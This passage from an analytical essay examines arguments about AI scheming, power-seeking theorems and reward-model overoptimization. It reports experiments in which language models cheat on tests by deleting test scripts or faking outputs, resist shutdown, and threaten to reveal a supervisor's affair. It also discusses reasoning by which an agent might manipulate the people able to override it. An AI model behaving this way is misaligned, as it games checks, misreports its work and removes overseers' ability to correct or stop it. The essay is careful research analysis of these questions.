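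Barnett and colleagues object in particular to how the book treats friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because many possible goals could make an AI play a friendly role, and most of those goals would turn out badly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share food, including a plan to poison everyone, but that suggestion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

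### Telling a correction from a retreat

Prose is imprecise, so a critic who formalizes an argument can honestly get it wrong, and a defender is entitled to say so. But a defender who would never admit defeat can say the same thing. Three checks help to separate these cases: whether the version the defender calls the real argument was in print before the critique, whether it avoids the assumption that failed, and whether it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. A version that appeared only after the critique may still be sound, but it is a new argument, and people who were persuaded by the old one do not yet have a reason to stay persuaded.

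Carlsmith's report of November 2023, which predates Belrose and Pope's essay, already contained the restaurants, the car parts, the hazy argument and his doubts about the strict one. In a footnote, he explains that he uses "count" loosely for a weighted measure, and that a real computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, so one could count them literally if necessary. Belrose and Pope quote the strict steps first and reach the hazy version only late in their essay, so readers who stopped early would have misunderstood what Carlsmith believes. "Strawman" is still too strong, because the strict steps are his, he wrote that something close to them accounts for a fair part of his estimate, and the essay addresses the version he prefers.

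Hubinger's earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, only partly supports his later account. It compares three kinds of model to Christ, who wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, and Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, more Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything in the long term. He presents this as a way of estimating how many bits it takes to specify each kind, which fits his later account. But "one Christ" makes little sense as a count of parameter settings, since a vast number of settings would produce the same model. When a listener asked whether he meant behaviour or parameters, he said that the two do not match one to one but that "it's pretty close", and that he usually meant one or the other. His later defence requires the match to be far from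 one to one, because if each function had about one setting, a count of settings would predict overfitting just as a count of functions does.

Hubinger's version does not make the failed assumption that all functions are equally likely, and it gives the right answer in the parallel case of generalization. To reach his conclusion about scheming, it also needs the claim that schemers take up more of the space than honest models when one counts every way of building each. In a later exchange under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter defends this claim by arguing that "the goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits come next, and that the shorter one leaves more bits free. Another participant asks what counting adds if simplicity already explains the result. With a coin, for example, almost every guess about the bias is wrong, but after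 600 heads in 1,000 tosses one can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

The same commenter concedes that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks this might hardly matter. Carlsmith guessed in his report that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He may be wrong, but his guess shows that one can correct the count as Hubinger asks and still not know whether it favors schemers.

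There is some reason to count parameter settings, since Turner cites evidence that the share of settings that compute a function is a good estimate of how likely training is to find it. If so, the dispute has an answer in principle, but the share is hard to work out for something as complicated as scheming. Hubinger says it gets "quite tricky" to connect realistic mathematical models of a network's starting tendencies to a property like deception.

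*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a later online post, uses a classic puzzle to show how much an answer can depend on the choice of what to count. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a chord, a straight line across the circle, at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Which meaning of "random" is correct depends on how the chord is made. The post draws the same lesson for an AI's goals, which come from a training process and not from a list.

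A commenter there replies that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals are a tiny fraction of almost any space, unless one builds in very specific information to favour them. The post's author responds that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it turned out not to be very hard for a selection process to produce legs repeatedly. Nobody knows how hard it is to make a selection process that reliably produces AIs that leave people alive. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still thinks counting gives some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counted space is from how developers train systems. That seems about right, and it means Carlsmith's hazy argument is a reason to investigate scheming but gives very little support for assigning it a high probability.

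The corrected versions are weakest at prediction. Hubinger's count fits the facts about generalization, but those facts were already known, and no one in the exchange used it to derive a result about scheming that an experiment could contradict. A participant in the later exchange cites an experiment in which a system was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right, not to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although an astronomical number of stranger rules also fitted the new training data. The reply was that such a simple system could not have schemed, so the result does not bear on systems that can. That is a fair point about the experiment, but the same reasoning rules out most of the tests anyone could run before the dangerous systems exist.

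Carlsmith's report offers more to test, though not in its counting argument. It suggests that training on shorter tasks would reduce the risk of scheming, as would training a model against deliberately difficult cases before it understands its situation. It also says that time pressure should hurt schemers more than other models. Researchers can look for these effects, and the report has a chapter on experiments that might help explain scheming.

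Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is harder to judge because their critics disagree about what it is. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges says it has always been a counting argument, like the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise because so few possible proteins work. Gyges cites a 2008 essay on the vast number of possible minds, and the new book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Gyges also says that the argument's defenders, when challenged, claim only that a dangerous AI is possible, which would be a retreat from the claim that training will probably produce one. Barnett and colleagues take the book's main support to be an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced creatures who want other things, such as ice cream. Refuting the counting argument would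 not refute that analogy. They attack it separately, arguing that evolution can adjust only genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network.

They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say it would most naturally predict that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it makes no such prediction about AIs too weak to win, their good behaviour is evidence neither for nor against it. One commenter on the essay defends arguments of the second sort, because there can be good reasons to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems. That may be so, but anyone who makes such an argument still has to say in advance how capable a system must be, and what it would have to do or fail to do, for them to give the argument up.

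## The view that the theorem should be repaired

When a proof turns out to need a false assumption, mathematicians usually look for a weaker assumption that still gives the result. Several researchers have taken this approach to the 2021 power-seeking theorem. They accept that trained systems do not follow optimal policies and need not pursue their reward, and they ask whether such systems would still tend to avoid shutdown. Replying that the refuted version was never the argument may leave critics with nothing definite to examine, whereas a repaired theorem has stated assumptions that they can test as they tested the old ones.

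### Retargetability in place of optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The outcomes are divided into two sets, such as shutdown and everything else. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to the rest if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours shutdown into one that favours the rest. Often several rearrangements do this. If there are n of them, and no two ever produce the same setting, then for any parameter, at least n times as many of its rearranged versions favour the rest as favour shutdown. The proof pairs up settings much as the 2021 proof did, but it doesn't require the procedure to choose the best outcome.

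One example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough. In the small world from earlier, a patient agent ends up shut down, at position A or at position B, and these three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach its threshold.

| Threshold | Assignments that favour the room | Ties | Assignments that favour shutdown | Average chance of shutdown |
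|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (only the best will do) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 (anything will do) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Lowering the agent's standards doesn't remove the tendency. The average chance of shutdown stays at one third, even for an agent that always chooses the worst outcome. Any procedure that depends only on the values must treat the three outcomes alike on average, and two of the three are in the room. So the tendency depends much more on how many outcomes the modeller has put on each side than on how hard the agent optimizes. Thorstad expects his objections to carry over to theorems that extend the 2021 model, and his Dreamland case does carry over. With three sleep states in place of shutdown, the same satisficer goes to sleep three times in five.

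The result also depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is safe and the other four actions are fatal. A procedure that chooses by the reward attached to each action will climb down under one permutation in five, so it usually dies. A procedure that chooses by the reward attached to what is on the screen a thousand steps later will usually climb down, because most of the possible screens require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over single actions less worrying and less useful in practice. That is reasonable, since developers want systems that achieve results, but it is a judgement about which systems people will build.

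Some procedures are not retargetable at all, such as one that always picks the same outcome or a system that copies human behaviour whatever reward anyone specifies. A system can also fail to be retargetable because it is incompetent. DQN, a deep learning system from 2015, never gets out of the game's first room, so changing the value of the treasures cannot send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, but will leave to fetch a sword if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. They suggest that present systems are harmless in this respect because they cannot learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against people's wishes.

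This repair answers the objection about optimality, and it replaces optimality with a condition that developers could check, at least in simulations, by rearranging the rewards and training again. It does not answer the objection that reward need not become the system's goal, as Turner and Tadepalli grant in a footnote. To apply the result to real systems, they add what they call speculation: that capable agents will pursue internally represented goals, and that different rewards will instil different goals. They predict that, if this is right, most settings of the reward function will produce agents that tend to seek power. Turner has since disowned both this paper and the 2021 one.

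### A goal compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two DeepMind researchers, try to add training to the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and that training shapes its goal, so the goal is not a random pick from all possible goals. They assume that the agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function. A goal is compatible with training if, in every state the agent visited during training, its action is the best one for that goal. In the game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both compatible.

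The agent then arrives in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others let it carry on. The rewards of unseen states made no difference in training, so swapping two of them turns one compatible goal into another. If any goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that favours carrying on. With n such states, at least n in every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90 per cent.

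Krakovna and Kramar list what they had to assume:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with equal chances.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- From the new state, the agent cannot get back to any state it saw in training.

They ask for further work on relaxing these assumptions and on how likely those assumptions are to hold. They also assume optimality in a new place, since the agent does whatever is best for the goal it has learned.

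The assumption about negative rewards matters more than it may seem to, because in a very small world the way shutdown is scored determines what the agent usually does. In the 2021 model, an agent that shuts down stays in the shutdown state and keeps collecting its reward, whereas here it collects that reward once. Suppose there is only one other state, the agent can stay there forever, and γ is 0.9. Carrying on then earns the equivalent of ten rewards and shutting down earns one. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the 2021 scoring. If they are random numbers between −1 and 0, as in a game that deducts points for every step, the agent chooses shutdown 95 per cent of the time.

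The assumption of equal chances is a bigger problem. As in Belrose and Pope's addition example, a random pick from everything that fits the training data would not generalize, but actual networks do. Under Krakovna and Kramar's random draw, training gives no information about how the agent values states it has not seen. Any system that generalizes in a regular way violates that assumption.

Their model meets the objection that reward is not the goal, and it partly meets Thorstad's complaint that the 2021 theorem leaves out training. Without the assumption of equal chances, the model shows only that good behaviour in training does not rule out a goal that would lead the agent to resist shutdown in a new situation. That is a reason to test systems in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't make resistance likely.

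### Many possible agents and one actual agent

Critics in online discussions object that these theorems describe an ensemble of agents, whereas developers train one. Turner and Tadepalli say that the tendency they describe holds across parameter settings. If the theorem applied, somebody who trained a thousand systems on a thousand permutations of a reward function would mostly get systems that seek power. But developers choose a reward function because they expect it to produce the behaviour they want, and when they get it wrong, the mistake is unlikely to resemble a random permutation.

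One could reply that people often use facts about groups to judge individuals, and in principle this is sound. An insurer who knows only a driver's age will go by the accident rate for that age. But that rate comes from records of real drivers, while a count of permutations is more like a table of every driver one could imagine, with no record of how many of each kind are on the road.

The objection has less force against Krakovna and Kramar. Developers choose the rewards they give in training, but they do not choose how the agent will value situations that never came up. They are uncertain about those values, and a range of goals compatible with training is a sensible way to represent that uncertainty. But developers know something about how networks generalize, and a model that treats every compatible goal as equally likely leaves out that knowledge.

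### Gallow's random desires

Philosophers have approached the question from decision theory, which needs no training procedure or reward signal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that they are as good as random, though he thinks both claims are open to doubt. "Random" means that no possible world can be expected to please her more than another, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as below it, and that her attitude to one world is no evidence of her attitude to the others. A world includes the choice that led to it, so an agent that loves calculating pi can mind being interrupted even if the interruption would get it more computers.

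In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When there are three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it tends to fall in the middle, and a middling option is seldom the one Sia most prefers. If Sia's attitudes follow a bell curve, the value of an even gamble over four worlds has half the spread of the value of a sure thing. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances that Sia most prefers each of the three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

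He also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. If her attitudes to the five are independent and follow the same distribution, she has a one in five chance of liking today's prize best, and she takes it only then. The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose that with altered desires she would certainly pick a, while with her present ones she could pick a or b. Keeping her desires gives her whichever of two worlds she prefers, and changing them gives her only one world, so on the same assumptions she keeps them two times in three. This is the same calculation as for the small world, with four assignments out of six.

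Gallow does not find a bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that having more choices is different from staying alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills her one time in six and otherwise brings her back to the same choice. Most of the plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she commits to a plan in advance, she will probably pull it. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who is asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. He calls the convergence thesis "mostly false" and thinks its grains of truth don't by themselves support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

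Thorstad and Turner's later essays attack counting goals. Gallow does not dispute the counting and still gets only weak biases, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to rescue the thesis by defending the count. His model also does not use the graphs and end screens that the 2021 theorem depends on. He does not try to say what desires training would produce.

Some commenters object to the result because similar worlds should please Sia to a similar degree, so her attitudes can't be independent. This objection is correct, but it does not always help the convergence thesis. If she values the four later prizes equally, she takes today's prize half the time instead of one time in five, and the bias towards waiting disappears. Others object to comparing only two plans at a time. If nearly every plan starts with acquiring tools, the best plan probably does too, even though any two plans are evenly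 matched. The bias towards later choices that Gallow finds in Sia accounts for part of this, but it can conflict with her bias towards certainty. Gallow told one commenter that he had "no idea" which would be stronger in the case they were discussing. He also asked critics of his distribution of desires which one they would use instead.

Gallow finds the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but even this is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

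### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney thinks the thesis gets something important right, and he tries to state it without the special assumptions of the earlier theorems, which fix the form of the agent's goals or the layout of its environment. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. At each point the agent can bring about certain lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, and Tarsney defines its power by the range of lotteries available. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is random in a loose sense. Swapping outcomes must not change how likely an assignment of utilities is, no kind of assignment is ruled out, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others.

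When this agent chooses between a more and a less powerful position, power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more powerful" means.

| The more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
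|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and others besides | Strict |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other offers and more, once some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction, once some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

Survival fits the first row, with some idealization. An agent that stays alive can choose to do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened if it had died, and it can also bring about other outcomes. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row because they help with almost anything, though Tarsney admits that treating them this way takes quite a bit more idealization.

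Gallow warned that the thesis becomes trivial if "power" means a useful ability that an agent can get without giving anything up, because even birthday candles are worth having on those terms. Tarsney replies that his agents would also make sacrifices or take risks to get power. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.5, complete control at 1, and a failed attempt to take control at 0. It will make the attempt as long as the chance of failure is below 50 per cent. If it values its present position at 0.95, it will make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below 5 per cent.

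In practice, an option rarely offers more of everything than its alternatives, and when each option opens some possibilities and closes others, there may be no fact about which gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions will work. In his example, there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. If it instead values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common, and this can't be inferred from symmetry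 between outcomes.

The difficulty goes away when power is absolute or nearly so. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a good chance of taking over almost completely, unless they already expect to do very well or the attempt would require great sacrifices. If future AI systems are instead among many agents, none of which can hope for anything like total control, the thesis may predict little.

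Tarsney's results hold for any finite tree, which at least partly answers the complaint that the theorems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. They do not answer Thorstad's question about harm. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, but he leaves the formal treatment to others. He also says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything close to random. His conclusion is firmer than Gallow's but conditional, and people may be able to influence whether the condition about near-absolute power is met, because it depends on the agent's circumstances.

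### An argument that counts no goals

A more recent attempt, Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), doesn't use a distribution over goals. It considers an agent that regards its goal as settled, and so sees no chance that human intervention would correct either the goal or its own mistakes in pursuing it. As long as people can override the agent, they may stop it before it has finished. Other things equal, this reduces how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, whether the goal is chess or paperclips. The agent therefore has something to gain from making an override less likely. Clark acknowledges that this reasoning is close to Omohundro's.

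Clark's addition concerns benevolent goals. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manipulate or control the few people who can override it. Suppose 1,000 people out of 8 billion hold that authority. Even if controlling them wiped out all of their welfare, total welfare would fall by only about one part in eight million, so any larger gain would make it worthwhile. The calculation assumes, among other things, that welfare adds up across people and that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare. Clark acknowledges that the second assumption is a stipulation.

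The objection about ensembles does not apply to this argument, because the argument concerns a given goal. Clark also replies to Gallow that a goal that takes time to achieve gives the agent a reason to keep running, however desires are distributed. But he concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". If every way of weakening human control would hinder the agent's goal more than help it, the agent has no reason to act on that incentive. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that is unsure of its goal, values correction, or was designed with incomplete preferences. How often trained systems hold settled goals is contested, and Clark does not claim otherwise.

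### Whether agreement among the models adds support

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats this literature as a series of confirmations when it describes the work on retargetability as suggesting that power-seeking incentives are "not an idiosyncrasy of a narrow model". Agreement between models can be good evidence. If several models make different false assumptions and reach the same conclusion, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. But their agreement doesn't show that the conclusion is independent of an assumption they all share.

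| Model | Goals it ranges over | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 theorem | All permutations of a reward function | Optimally |
| Turner and Tadepalli | All permutations of the parameter that sets the target | By any retargetable procedure |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Goals that fit training, all equally likely | Optimally for the learned goal |
| Gallow | Desires drawn independently for each world | By maximizing expected utility |
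| Tarsney | Utility functions from any symmetric distribution | By maximizing expected utility |
| Clark | One settled goal | By maximizing expected utility |

Turner and Tadepalli's result is good evidence that the tendency does not come from optimality, and Tarsney's is good evidence that it does not come from discounted rewards or the shape of a particular graph. But the first five models all spread their weight evenly, in one way or another, over goals that nobody has observed. Tarsney notes that he and Turner both rely on permutations to say what holds for "most" goals. If such a count is a poor guide to what training produces, all five models have the same problem.

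Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks counting goals has a 30 per cent chance of being a fair guide to training and, independently, that trained systems have a one in three chance of being close enough to optimal. The 2021 theorem then has a 10 per cent chance of applying to those systems. Replacing optimality with retargetability might raise this to nearly 30 per cent. Further theorems that count goals could not raise it above 30 per cent, because they would also depend on counting goals being a fair guide to training.

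The right-hand column contains another shared assumption. Everyone except Turner and Tadepalli measures how well an action serves a goal by the expected value of its results. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of "promoting" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous form of convergence. The formal models fix what promotion means by definition, so their agreement is not evidence against him.

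The models also disagree about survival. Tarsney finds that it is strictly convergent, while Gallow finds no general bias towards it. Much of the difference comes from what they count as an outcome. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same result, so staying alive can only add possibilities. Gallow's agent, Sia, may care about the difference and may prefer to be dead. Tarsney accepts that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have strong preferences about their own actions, though he thinks weaker forms of convergence might still hold. Whether a random agent favours survival therefore depends on a modelling choice, and these theorems don't show which choice suits a trained system.

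Clark's argument adds more independent support than another argument from counting goals would, because it could be right even if such counting is worthless. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model has the same advantage, because it assumes an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live. The difficulty for both is whether training produces agents with settled or indifferent goals.

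Thorstad, building on Gallow, suggests that the missing assumptions may have to cover how the system is built, how well it learns and what it is trained on. For Krakovna and Kramar's model, this would mean replacing the equal chances with the odds that training actually gives each compatible goal. The share that avoids shutdown could then be higher or lower than n in n + 1.

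## What trained systems do, apart from any theorem

Researchers can also look for the feared behaviour in trained systems without proving anything, and refuting a theorem does not change their results. In the earlier example with invented odds, someone who lowered their estimate from 40 per cent back to 25 when the theorem failed could start from 25 and multiply the odds again for each new experiment.

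An experiment on a trained system may confirm a worry without confirming the theorem about it. If the boat in the racing game circles, its designers were right to worry, but it may circle because training happened to reinforce turning left rather than because circling is optimal. The behaviour supports a theorem only if it occurs for the reason the theorem gives. In the power-seeking theorems, the reason is that more goals are best served where more options are open. In the Goodhart theorems, the reason is a particular kind of error or omission in the proxy.

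### A proxy that helps and then harms

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment on proxies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how far one can optimize a learned reward before the results get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model compare pairs of answers and used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

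They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

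The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5, and returns to zero, the starting model's average, at a distance of 5. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers, n.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
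|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the formula could have failed the test.

The curves support the worry in a moderate form, since optimizing harder helps at first, then stops helping, then does harm. This harm can't be explained by proxy error that is independent of the gold reward if both follow bell curves, because the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the harm to optimization producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length when the answers are already too long. Gao and colleagues liken this to Zhuang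 and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. But they did not test this explanation separately, and the unlimited loss that their formulas imply lies far beyond anything they measured. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in other reward models, also suspect that error depends on true value.

Some of the results are reassuring. Larger proxies withstood more optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger model did not exploit the proxy much sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They also calculated, without testing it, that retraining the proxy on fresh ratings along the way would raise the final reward. Their set-up leaves out any gap between what people rate highly and what they want, so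 it may understate the problem.

Later experiments found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits those results too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and derived a new law that includes the amount of preference data. Both papers still use a language model in place of people.

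### Passing the test without doing the task

Newer models have manipulated their tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language model agents had to beat a chess engine, and some tampered with the game when they were losing.

In June 2026 such cheating spoiled an attempt by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks prohibited, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. On METR's standard set-up, the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that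 of any public model METR had tested.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

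Azarm and colleagues found cheating in a different setting, where seven models administered a Linux computer in a sandbox and automated tests checked each task. The rate of cheating, as judged by a language model, was about 9 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. After 15 turns of failing to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini, unable to build a database program, made a fake one that gave the outputs the tests checked for. Grok 4 Fast hardly cheated, but it usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43 per cent of them. Azarm and colleagues infer that cheating takes ability, pressure to succeed and persistence. This fits the idea that a proxy fails when something optimizes it hard.

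These cases support the worry behind Goodhart's law but not the theorem about heavy-tailed error. A test with only two results, pass and fail, has no extreme scores, so heavy tails cannot explain why a model cheats on it. Someone who learned that the heavy-tail assumption fails and concluded that reward hacking was not a problem would have been wrong about these models.

The omitted-attribute model fits better, because the tests check only the result, not how the AI system got it. But the model's theorem describes a complete optimizer that pushes the omitted attribute to its minimum, while the AI systems on the Linux computer did most of their tasks without cheating. The evidence also does not show that training on flawed rewards caused the cheating. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often systems cheat.

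### Resisting shutdown

Experiments on power-seeking are harder to interpret because models follow instructions, and an instruction may give them a reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research presents its test as a check on the prose argument. It notes that researchers had predicted for decades that smarter AIs would learn to prevent their own shutdown to finish their tasks.

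The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. A model works through a list of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that requesting the next problem will trigger a script that shuts it down. It counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that that instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

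A Google DeepMind team had already offered a rival explanation of an earlier version of the test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it treated the maths as its main goal. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice might be part of a puzzle. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room in which a player is warned that taking the key will end the game and assumes the warning is part of it. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt gave it priority over the task. They also complied when asked to shut down only after finishing the task.

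In the comments, readers and investigators disagreed about whether this explanation answers the worry. One investigator distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task it was just given, from a general tendency toward self-preservation. A model with the general tendency has been trained into preserving itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. He thought the narrow kind could explain everything in the test. A commenter replied that the worry has always been about this narrow kind of reasoning, and that a model would not need a lasting goal if it worked out in every session that staying on helps with its current task. The investigator answered that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also tell the model that their consent comes first.

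The commenter is right about the informal thesis, since Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need a separate survival drive either. The investigator is also right that the danger is much smaller if a sentence in the prompt removes the behaviour, though he and his colleagues don't claim that such sentences will work in every situation. The theorem is about what most goals would favour, which the test cannot show because it involves only one goal, finishing the maths.

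Another experiment's results are harder to explain by the task the models were given. Thorstad describes how Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then threatened to reveal the affair. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda quotes a description of a variant in which most models still resorted to blackmail, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement system would have the same priorities. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, and others distrusted what they had read about the replacement. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

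Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect critics to deny that future systems probably will too without substantial intervention. He does not accept that they would resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He objects that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, that it was one study of one task, that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and that clearer instructions reduced it. These objections fairly limit what we can infer from the test, although it would be hard to safely run an experiment with something harmful at stake.

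### Changing whether a shortcut helps

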